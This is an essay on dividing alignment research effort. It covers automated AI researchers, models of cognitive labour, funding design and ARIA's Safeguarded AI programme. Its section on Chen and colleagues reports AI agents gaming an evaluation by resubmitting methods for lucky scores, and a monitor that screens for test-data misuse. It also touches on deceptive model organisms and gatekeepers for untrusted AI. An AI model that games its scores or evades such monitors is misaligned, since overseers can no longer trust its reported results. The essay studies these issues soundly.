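OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team's original deadline. In 2023 the company wanted an automated alignment researcher, whereas the system it now plans could work on alignment among other things. That system would also help build more capable AI, and OpenAI admits it cannot assume that alignment will keep pace.

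### Research with a score

The best evidence for the plan comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. After OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up, Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Hendrik Kirchner was among the researchers who had left the company.

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor then checked the agent's code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the code passed, the agent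 trained a small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the result with the other four.

For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests. That mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

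On all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and could learn from the scores, while the people could not revise their ideas. The best of 150 noisy scores is also probably due partly to luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest.

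Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks and on hiding uncertainty, the agents switched to a different kind of training once it scored better. But they rarely strayed far from the dominant literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique. When a judge required more novelty, the winning method did much better in simulated conversations about power seeking and worse in those about sycophancy.

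The study also includes an early test of the plan's central step, using a weaker system to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours making training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. The best model trained on this data scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, although the early version had already received some alignment training.

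Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. They note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents cannot improve a score for a failure that nobody knows how to measure.

### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of work that Chen and colleagues left out. The study took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

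They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering and began with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own. Their failures were mostly in metastrategy. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six ways to detect when new data differ from the data a model has seen, and rejected all six within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets. With about 110 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist.

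Steinhardt advised running informative tests early. These agents tested early, but their tests were too weak to justify dropping an idea. They then made the opposite mistake and kept a failing project. The AI reviewers in the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, yet neither agent started again. They narrowed their claims, added caveats, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

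GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, failed in similar ways on a repeat of one project. The study is small, though, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and their instructions required the agent to produce a paper, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result.

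Both studies used Opus 4.8, so their results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the model. An agent with a reliable score can find out within an hour that another method works better. Without one, it has to judge whether a disappointing experiment reflects a bad idea or a bad test, and the plan would eventually leave that judgement to AI. Someone waiting for AI to do open-ended research could repeat the second study every six months with new questions and start the work themselves if the papers are still failing by a chosen date.

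### Whether people can check the work

Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares people who have AI do alignment research to a client who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request is impossible, or to tell a real expert from a confident fraud. Worse, Wentworth thinks the people relying on AI may not notice when the research has failed, so they can't improve it by trial and error. This is close to Kosoy's objection that incrementalists have no adequate check.

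A reviewer of the post replied that checking an idea is usually easier than inventing it, since otherwise someone who solved alignment could never convince anybody else. The reviewer thought that people could benefit from research done by AI if they moved slowly and examined each proposal, but agreed that a reckless company might follow reckless advice from its own AI.

Checking alignment research can be easier than doing it and still be too hard. *Training AI to do alignment research* describes this worry before disputing it. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano both made reasonable points about how suddenly AI would advance, but many readers could not tell who was right. Long arguments from an AI could leave them just as unsure.

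Suppose agents produce 100 results, of which 10 are sound. A reviewer who accepts 90% of the sound results and 20% of the unsound ones accepts 9 sound and 18 unsound results, so a third of what she accepts is sound. If she learns enough to accept only 5% of the unsound results, that share rises to about two-thirds. A modest gain in expertise can make a large difference, which supports Wentworth's advice to study the problem now.

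Bowkis and colleagues add two reasons why the reviewer's task may get harder. Training AI on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the ones that remain are harder to spot. The results may also share a flaw. If ten papers each have an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten instead rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they could all fail together 10% of the time. They also consider human judgement systematically unreliable for deciding which research directions to pursue.

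Carlsmith proposes automating alignment research in stages. He thinks people have a good record of judging ordinary experimental science, so AI should do experimental alignment research first. The experiments could then improve the methods people use to check more conceptual work. This seems the best available order, but someone still has to decide whether a method that worked in the experiments will work on the conceptual questions, where nobody knows the right answers.

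### What each view would do now

| View | Work for people now | Work for AI |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Basic theory, until very late | Some of the remaining research, if time is short |
| Carlsmith | Better ways to evaluate research and detect scheming; preparing for automation | Experiments first, conceptual research later |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Testing agents on finished research with known answers; hiding errors in research to see whether reviewers find them | Tasks that people cannot judge well, only once training for them is reliable |
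| Chen and colleagues | Choosing and building tests; refining promising methods | Searching for training methods that reduce measurable failures |

These views differ most on how much research to hand over to AI systems later. Under all of them, people would do work now that helps them recognise good research, instead of simply waiting. The waiting calculation also supports this, because current agents already speed up the search for a better score but help much less with judging whether the score matters.

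For the group of five, that would mean letting agents produce many of the models in its collection of deceptive systems. The researchers would spend their time checking that these models resemble ones that learn to deceive on their own. Otherwise, the agents would only fill the collection with the wrong examples faster.

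## Dividing approaches among the researchers of a field

A field can change direction even if none of its current members do. Suppose 80 of a field's 100 researchers work on one approach and 20 on another. If 100 newcomers arrive over the next few years and all choose the second approach, its share of the field rises from 20% to 60% without anyone retraining or dropping a project. Long personal commitments like Wentworth's are therefore less risky for the field than for the person who makes them.

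But this works only if people first commit to different approaches and the newcomers can tell which one deserves their effort.

### Ten researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked whether a community of sensible scientists could divide its effort badly. In his fable, a group of chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays give a chemist the better chance, so they all use X-rays. They never find the structure, because only the models would have worked.

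A made-up case with numbers shows how much a field can lose in this way. Ten researchers choose between method A and method B. With n people working on it, A succeeds with probability 0.5n ÷ (n + 2), and B with probability 0.25n ÷ (n + 1). Each extra person adds less than the one before, and however many people join, A stays below 50% and B below 25%. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them works is

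1 − (1 − chance of A) × (1 − chance of B).

| People on A | People on B | A works | B works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 41.7% | 0% | 41.7% |
| 9 | 1 | 40.9% | 12.5% | 48.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 40.0% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 7 | 3 | 38.9% | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 35.7% | 20.8% | 49.1% |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 22.7% | 22.7% |

The field does best with seven people on A and three on B, even if all ten agree that A is the better method. But a researcher who picks the method more likely to succeed will choose A even at that split, because A is still about twice as likely to work. She would do better to pick the method where her work adds more to the field's chance of success. If ten people are already working on A, an eleventh adds 0.6 percentage points to that chance by joining them and 7.3 points by working on B alone.

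The researchers don't need to know these probabilities exactly. Any split that puts five to eight people on A gives at least a 49% chance of success, so the serious mistake is to assign nobody to B.

The assumption of independence matters more. Suppose both methods rely on an idea that has a 60% chance of being true, and both fail if it is false, but each method's overall chance of success stays the same. The seven-to-three split then gives a 45.5% chance of success, and its gain over putting everyone on A shrinks from 8.7 percentage points to 3.8. If B could work only in cases where A worked too, splitting the group would only weaken A. Kitcher went to the other extreme and assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods could not both succeed. On that assumption, seven to three is still the best split, with a 57.6% chance of success.

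A field can look more diverse than it is when its approaches could fail for the same reasons. Two interpretability tools that read the same activations from the same model might easily fail together, while a mathematical theory of deception and a set of interpretability tools would probably fail for different reasons.

Kitcher also worked out when a field should not divide at all. In one version of his model, a method's chance of success with n people is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the most it could ever reach and k measures how quickly it responds to extra effort. A field of N people should then divide only if

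ln(p for A ÷ p for B) < k × N.

If A is twice as promising as B and k is 0.1, ten people should split eight to two, but five people should all work on A. Conjecture reasoned similarly when it settled on one agenda. A small group may be right to concentrate on one approach while the field around it spreads across several.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving continents would require impossibly large forces. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway, and Kitcher thinks science was better off because they did. He says the same of Joseph Priestley, even though Priestley was wrong. Priestley defended the phlogiston theory of burning long after nearly every other chemist had abandoned it. He may have been unreasonable, but Kitcher thinks it did the community no harm for a handful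 of people to keep trying to make the theory work.

Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it does not by itself give anyone a reason to keep working on an unpopular theory, as Priestley did with phlogiston. Kitcher points out that a scientist who wants to find the truth herself has little reason to pursue a theory she thinks is probably false. Pursuing it makes sense only when she considers what other scientists are doing.

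### Prizes and credit

Kitcher then imagined a second community of chemists, who care only about winning a prize for finding the structure. They may do better than the high-minded ones.

Suppose that, among the ten researchers, everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, and that if both methods work, each is equally likely to have succeeded first. With all ten on A, each has a 4.2% chance of winning. The first to leave for B has a 9.9% chance, the second 6.7% and the third 5.0%. A fourth would have only a 4.1% chance on B, compared with 5.0% for staying on A, so no one else moves. The selfish researchers therefore reach the best split, seven on A and three on B, without anyone planning it.

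The exact match is partly luck, and in general Kitcher's prize-seekers only come near the best division. They can also get stuck on A. If B cannot succeed with fewer than three people, the first person to leave A has no chance of the prize, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. Three people who moved together would each have a 5.0% chance instead of 4.2%. He concludes that some autocracy in laboratories can make a community more flexible. The leaders of MIRI and Conjecture had this sort of power, but some of their researchers left when the organisations changed direction, so a director may not be able to move everybody.

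Under science's "priority rule", the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and a scientist who makes it a week later gets little. The philosopher Michael Strevens defends the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) as a way of distributing effort among research programmes to benefit society most. It suits cases where a second success adds little. For example, once somebody has found the structure of a molecule, finding it again is not very useful. If the rule works well, promising new ideas attract people and crowded ones stop attracting them. Strevens did not think it always works well, and he examined ways it can go wrong in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013).

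Competition for priority also has side effects. The model in Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2020) predicts that the most important projects attract the most competitors, who rush the work for fear of losing the race, so these projects end up with the lowest quality research. *Novelty versus Replicability* argues that the priority rule systematically discourages people from repeating earlier studies. That would be a serious problem in alignment, where it is very valuable for a second team to confirm a safety result.

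A more basic difficulty in applying these models to alignment is that Kitcher assumes everyone can recognise a correct answer once somebody has it. Alignment researchers can't, so they have no way to award a prize for one. In later models that allowed a field to have several competing standards, the usual conclusion that self-interest divides labour well did not hold in general. Without an agreed way to recognise a solution, people tend to get credit for work that their colleagues can see and assess quickly, whether or not it brings a solution closer.

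### Who hears about which results

A field that starts with its researchers well divided among approaches may not stay that way. Researchers read each other's results, so one run of bad luck can persuade everybody to give up on a good approach.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a computer model, first in a 2007 paper and then in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009). In the earlier version, up to ten researchers choose between two treatments. The researchers know that the old one succeeds 50% of the time. The new one succeeds 50.1% of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random opinion about which rate is correct. In every round, each researcher tries her preferred treatment 1,000 times, then revises her opinion using her own results and those of her contacts.

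Using the old treatment teaches nobody anything about the new one, so if all the researchers switch to the old treatment, they never find out that they were wrong.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that the new treatment is better. If she sees only 470 successes in a batch of 1,000 trials, she should lower her estimate to about 54% and keep testing the treatment. After three such batches, which would be very unlucky, her estimate should be 42% and she should switch to the old treatment. If everyone sees everyone else's results, the same three batches could push the whole community to switch at once. If the researchers form a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, someone on the far side will not have seen the bad batches. She keeps testing the new treatment, and her results may eventually persuade the others to return to it.

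Zollman found that groups with limited communication were slower but more likely to reach the right answer. Stubbornness had a similar benefit, since a researcher who starts out nearly certain of an approach keeps testing it through a run of bad results. When a group had both limited communication and stubborn members, however, they never stopped disagreeing and so never settled on the right answer. Researchers therefore need to pursue different approaches for long enough to test them fairly, and then converge.

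This is a weak argument for keeping researchers apart. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports reruns of the simulation with many other settings, at least 10,000 for each. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Larger groups hardly benefited either. With Zollman's original success rates, a ring of 100 researchers found the right answer in 100% of runs, compared with 99.12% for a fully connected group, but it took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20.

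Less communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning the options were nearly equal, the researchers were few or each round produced little data. Rosenstock and her colleagues also think these cases have better remedies. Some researchers can keep testing the option that looks worse, and the community can demand more data before dropping an option. Everyone can then use all the evidence. In a related model they examined, where researchers often try the less favoured option on purpose, well-connected groups did better than rings.

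The historical support for Zollman's effect has weakened too. The standard example is stomach ulcers, which bacteria often cause. According to the usual account, doctors dropped the bacterial explanation too early because they all accepted a study that Palmer published in 1954. But researchers who later searched the medical literature from the decade before it concluded that doctors had already abandoned the explanation. They suspected that other examples of harm from too much communication would be hard to find.

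Alignment seems to have the features that make the effect possible, since it has few researchers, little decisive data and rival approaches that are hard to tell apart. Something like it may already have happened. A commenter on Wentworth's essay *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that all work of that kind was doomed. If so, they read too much into the decision, which depended heavily on how little time MIRI expected to have. Seeing the technical details would probably have helped them more than hearing less from MIRI.

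Researchers can also keep a field diverse by deliberately choosing approaches that others have not tried. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists moving across a landscape where each spot is one way of studying a topic and its height is the importance of what people learn there. "Followers" prefer spots that others have tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. Groups of mavericks did far better than groups of followers or of scientists who ignored one another, and adding mavericks to a group of followers made the followers more productive. But the simulated scientists can tell at each step whether they have reached a more important approach, while an alignment researcher who tries an unusual approach may not know for ten years.

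Diversity is not always worth having, either. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn that whatever keeps a community diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. If a field faces a deadline, a long delay could be as bad as a wrong choice.

### Hundreds of angles

After MIRI's leaders stopped concentrating on technical research, one of its employees proposed a division of labour for the whole field. Hundreds of people would try hundreds of angles on alignment, and a large part of the field would then move to whichever unusual approach had produced the best results. The employee wanted more research that would probably fail but would help a great deal if it worked.

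The same employee saw several obstacles: nobody knew in advance which angles would work, and few people were trying to solve the problem at all. In MIRI's view, nearly all of these people relied on optimistic assumptions, such as that the first very powerful AI systems would be safe by default. Projects that share such an assumption would probably fail together.

The second half of the proposal is harder than the first. Suppose 300 people try 300 angles for a year, and three of the angles are sound. A fairly good test passes 80% of sound angles and 5% of unsound ones. About 17 angles will pass, but only two or three of them will be sound, so a field that moved everybody to the most impressive one would usually choose an unsound one. If the 17 then went through a second, independent test that was equally good, fewer than three would pass on average, and about 72% of those would be sound. The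 field should therefore move people in stages and keep working on several of the remaining angles for a while.

The division of researchers among approaches should also depend on how much one person can do in a year. If an approach needs three people to produce any results, 300 researchers can adequately test only 100 approaches.

### Under the streetlight

In December 2024, Wentworth published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. He says that most people in AI safety now work on easy problems instead of problems that could plausibly decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

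He explains this mainly by selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each get a few months of funding. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check. She learns why this is hard, sees that she is making no progress and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He has some small results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

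A field can shift toward easy problems like Bob's even if nobody believes they are more important. If 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and after a year 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have visible progress, then funders who renew only those researchers will keep five people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. The share working on easy problems rises from half to nearly nine-tenths. In Kitcher's model, people leave a crowded method because they expect a better chance of the prize elsewhere. Here the reward is for visible output, which draws everyone toward easy problems.

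Wentworth adds that individuals flinch when they glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to begin. They turn back to an easier version, then find a reason for having done so. He also suspects that the head of an AI company who wants to build powerful AI quickly will adopt whichever safety theory best fits that goal.

The selection argument is good, and it fits March's observation that organisations favour work with quick, clear returns. But, as Wentworth notes, it explains why a field would gather on easy problems whether or not they were the right ones. He assumes they are mostly the wrong ones and refers readers to other posts for the arguments. His account of flinching is weaker, because it lets him treat any defence of the easier work as a rationalisation.

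A year later, a reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is people correctly choosing problems they can make progress on. If one problem is ten times as important as another but progress on it is 25 times less likely, the less important one is the better choice. Wentworth would presumably answer that progress on many of the easier problems contributes nothing to survival. The two sides disagree about how much the easier problems are worth, which the selection argument cannot settle.

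People who begin with tractable work may also find new directions through it. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers learned skills from working on sparse autoencoders that they now use on quite different projects. Alice might have stayed in technical research if she had started with something that taught her useful methods. The reviewer also repeated Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor and a few people do good work anyway. If so, having many researchers on tractable problems does little harm as long as they do not take the money and attention that the others need.

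Another reviewer found much of the post insightful but doubted that researchers have to attack the central problem directly, arguing that people with well-developed judgement can do excellent alignment research by following their curiosity. An organiser of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had cited as an exception, was flattered but thought it silly to dismiss nearly everything else.

Figures on who works on what would help a little. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers work on that approach. That range is wide, and the category covers several kinds of work, including probes, steering and audits for hidden goals. The page's list of people connected with the approach includes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, so it doesn't show who does the research full time.

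If pragmatic interpretability responded to extra people like method A in the ten-researcher example, doubling its researchers from 30 to 60 would raise its chance of success only from 46.9% to 48.4%. Nobody knows how its chance of success really changes with the number of researchers. Testing Wentworth's claim would require comparing such estimates across all approaches and then deciding which approaches address problems that matter. People who agree on the headcounts could still disagree about which problems matter.

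Wentworth proposes recruiting different people. He blames the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, for supplying capable but ordinary science and engineering students. He thinks progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of someone with a physics doctorate, and he would like such people to form a community mostly separate from the present field. The first reviewer said he was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers. Separation might protect a new approach from being judged too soon, as in Zollman's model. But a community of physicists could have its own blind spots, and it would hear less from the people best placed to point them out.

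### An attempt to produce new agendas

Conjecture had already tried to widen the field by finding unusual people. Its Refine programme looked for resourceful, unorthodox thinkers who would develop research agendas radically different from the existing ones, as Wentworth and Kosoy had done. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), written by the organiser a few weeks after the first group finished, reports what the five participants were doing:

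- Two were pursuing their own ideas, which were not radically different from established approaches.
- One was still working out a direction.
- One had found a neglected way to help the field grow.
- One wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

By the organiser's count, none of the five participants had met the target. He thought the main problem was that he had not pushed hard enough for it at any stage. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (an online community interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI), so the applicants were alike in many ways, and there was no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought Refine should have insisted more strongly on selecting people who wanted to start at once, could handle independent research, produced their own ideas and changed their minds when wrong.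 Each participant needed to improve in at least one of these respects. He would also have started the programme with a survey of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in people's models of alignment.

The first explanation is the most convincing, because a programme cannot select for differences that its applicants don't have. The proposed survey of existing research might save participants from repeating old mistakes, but it could easily work against the aim by teaching them to think like everyone else.

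The result is weak evidence about whether such a programme can work. Even if one participant in five were expected to produce a radically new agenda, a group of five would produce none about a third of the time. The organiser also counted new agendas within weeks, whereas Wentworth's own agenda has taken years to develop. By then the participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and every participant said they would highly recommend the programme.

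Conjecture did not plan a second group. The organiser had come to doubt the programme's goal, because training people to find new directions leaves them to work out the hardest question, which is what needs doing. He thought this could make sense if the deadline were distant, or for somebody with no ideas of his own, but he had a plan and preferred to work on it. His choice had a downside for the field that he did not bear himself. Working on his own plan added one approach, but even if only one in ten participants produced a new agenda, the programme would have added as many by the end of its second group of five.

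## How funders fix or revise research programmes

Researchers usually depend on outside funding, and its terms limit what they can try. A group with a one-year grant will sensibly choose work that can show results within a year, even if its members think a slower approach is better. A six-year grant would let them take the slower approach, but the funder could not easily move the money if that approach failed an early test or a better group applied in the second year.

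Funders can reduce this conflict by choosing what they commit to. For example, they can guarantee a researcher's salary without requiring her to stick to one approach, or guarantee funding for several approaches only through a cheap first stage.

### Several prototypes, then one aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson studied cheap first stages of R&D projects while at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. His *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) models mathematically when to run competing projects side by side. Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) works through the main example from Nelson's 1961 journal article on the subject.

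An air force wants a new fighter but can't tell which of several designs will be easy to develop. Building and flying a prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests have a 40% chance of showing that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
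|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

A second prototype raises the chance of finding at least one good design from 40% to 64%. A good design saves $50 million, so the extra 24 percentage points are worth $12 million, more than the prototype costs. A third adds only 14.4 points, worth $7.2 million, so it is worth building only if finishing sooner also has value. Nelson assumed that the air force would spend $1 million to finish a month sooner, and under that assumption three prototypes is the best number.

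Scherer objects that Nelson left out the strategy in the last row, in which the air force starts a new prototype only if the previous one disappoints. This strategy is the cheapest in the table but the slowest. On these figures, it beats building two or three prototypes at once only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. Working in sequence is also more attractive when lessons from each project can improve the next. An alignment funder who expects a deadline within a few years has a strong reason to pay for parallel work anyway, because there may not be time for three attempts in a row.

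Nelson's argument holds only if the prototypes are cheap compared with the whole programme and early work substantially reduces the uncertainty. RAND's description of *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* includes the second condition, which alignment funders will find harder to meet. If the test flights put 30% of designs in the wrong category, a second prototype would raise the chance of choosing a good design only from 40% to about 50%. That improvement is worth roughly $4.8 million in development costs, or $7.7 million if the air force also counts the time saved, which no longer justifies spending $10 million.

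The most famous parallel programme produced the atomic bomb. According to Scherer, US officials at first supported five ways of making bomb material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and carried four of them into production. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they considered centrifuges one of the best options, but in November 1942 they cancelled the centrifuge plant because the method had proved intractable. If they had chosen only one method in 1941, they might have chosen centrifuges. Centrifuges later worked and became the preferred method of poorer countries, so the approach was sound, but the officials were right to drop it given their deadline.

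### Paying for people instead of projects

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity, selects individual biomedical researchers and funds them for years at a time. It lets them decide what to work on and tolerates early failure. The NIH, the main public funder of US medical research, mostly funds specific projects. Its grants have shorter review cycles, and applicants have to say more precisely what they will do.

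Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether these terms affect the research. They could not assign scientists to funders at random, so they compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had similar records, giving more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI investigators. They tracked each group's output over time. HHMI appointments appeared to raise the number of papers by about 40% and to nearly double the number among the most cited 1%. HHMI investigators also moved into new lines of research more often.

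The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and expresses doubt that other funders could reproduce it on a large scale, since HHMI supports a narrow elite. Azoulay himself was unsure how well the model would scale. Selection could also explain part of the result. Two biologists might have equally good publications, but one might also have an unpublished result that will make her famous. If HHMI hears about it and appoints her, her later success will look like an effect of the award, and no comparison of past records can correct for this. HHMI awards also differ from NIH grants in several ways, so the study can't show whether the longer term, the freedom or the tolerance of failure mattered most.

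An award to a person gives a researcher security without tying them to an approach. With such an award, someone like Wentworth could work on abstraction for six years, or drop it after two without asking anyone. A six-year grant for natural latents would give him the same income but also a reason to continue after he had stopped believing in the idea. Choosing the people is hard, though. HHMI can look at a biologist's record of discoveries, while an alignment funder has to judge people whose work may not have produced anything the whole field accepts.

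### ARIA's original plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lets its programme directors change a programme while it is running. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme changed substantially in 2025.

ARIA published the programme's first thesis in early 2024. The programme director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, wanted to show that people could use powerful AI to run systems such as electricity grids without trusting it. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid. A "gatekeeper" would check the proposal against a mathematical model of the grid and a precise statement of what counts as safe, and reject it if the estimated probability of harm was too high. Dalrymple hoped that working examples would help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers of this kind.

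A call for proposals from April 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), describes three technical areas:

- **Scaffolding:** open-source tools for writing the mathematical models and safety requirements.
- **Machine learning:** AI systems that would help write the models, reason about them, check proposed plans and train controllers.
- **Applications:** trials and products for particular industries, such as energy, transport and healthcare.

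ARIA planned to give one UK non-profit £18 million to cover the whole machine-learning area until the end of 2027. First it would divide £1 million among up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, who would spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Other applicants could enter the second phase without this money. Every proposal had to include at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders, and ARIA warned that it might choose nobody.

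This resembles Nelson's strategy in that several teams worked in a first stage that cost about a twentieth of the total, but they wrote plans instead of building prototypes. From the plans, ARIA would have learned which teams had thought carefully about the research and about running a secure organisation, but much less about whether the technical approach worked. ARIA had a reason to put everything in one place. It thought the finished systems could be dangerous in the wrong hands, and five laboratories would be harder to secure than one. But this meant making its largest commitment while most of the technical uncertainty remained.

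ARIA encouraged applicants to list many research directions and told them to expect to drop most of them during the award. It also asked them to measure what off-the-shelf AI could already do, and to predict how their own work and general progress in AI would each improve their results.

### How ARIA cancelled the award

The deadline for the £18 million award was 1 October 2025, according to ARIA, but the agency stopped the selection close to that date because of general progress in AI. Dalrymple explains the decision in a 28 November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

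Dalrymple had mentioned to Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not select no team. The technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped at once. Dalrymple had not considered this but quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved it on a call.

Dalrymple had thus changed his mind about the award before he considered cancelling the competition for it. He was following a published timetable, and someone less involved in the programme had to point out that he could stop. An outside reviewer might do the same for a research group that is continuing a project out of habit.

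His reason was that AI companies would probably produce many of the necessary capabilities soon anyway. Each of the last four or five leading models had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded expectations.

A grant can be worth much less if companies are likely to do the same work. Suppose a non-profit has a 30% chance of success with the grant, and companies have an independent 20% chance of supplying the same thing in time. The grant then has a 24% chance of making the difference. If the companies' chance rises to 80%, that falls to 6%. The true figure may be lower still, because if the companies fail, the problem may be too hard for the non-profit as well.

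The evidence was less direct than this calculation suggests, because METR's data mostly concerned software, while the award was also supposed to pay for mathematical models of power grids and other physical systems. An AI system can get quick feedback on a program by running it, but finding out that a model of a power grid omits a rare kind of failure may take years. Dalrymple's explanation covers the award's technical purpose much better than its second purpose. ARIA also wanted a non-profit with strong security and a board whose only duty was to use the technology for the public good, which companies were much less likely to supply.

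ARIA had also set no threshold for cancelling. It had reserved the right to choose nobody if no team inspired enough confidence, but it cancelled because of progress outside the competition. It was already asking applicants to test off-the-shelf models, so it could have named a score at which it would withdraw the award. Applicants would then have known about the risk and could have monitored it themselves.

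### The second thesis

ARIA did not cut the programme's budget. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, reports that the £18 million went to the first technical area, now called "Tooling". Researchers in this area are building software that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work, meaning programs or designs mathematically proven to meet a precise specification. A small, trusted program checks each proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

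These tools should become more useful as AI improves, which makes them a safer investment than specialised AI systems that a company's next model might replace. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models with the tools. A model can learn to pass a set of test cases without solving the general problem, but a proof has to cover every case. People still have to write the right specification, because a program can be proved to meet a wrong one.

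ARIA also changed the programme's applications. According to the main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of grants for physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. First-round projects could continue to their planned end, and a few might get extensions. ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

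An earlier US military research programme, HACMS, had shown that this kind of verification could work. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple gave his interview. The main obstacle had been the labour of writing proofs, which grew quickly with the size of the software. Ammann expects AI to reduce that labour.

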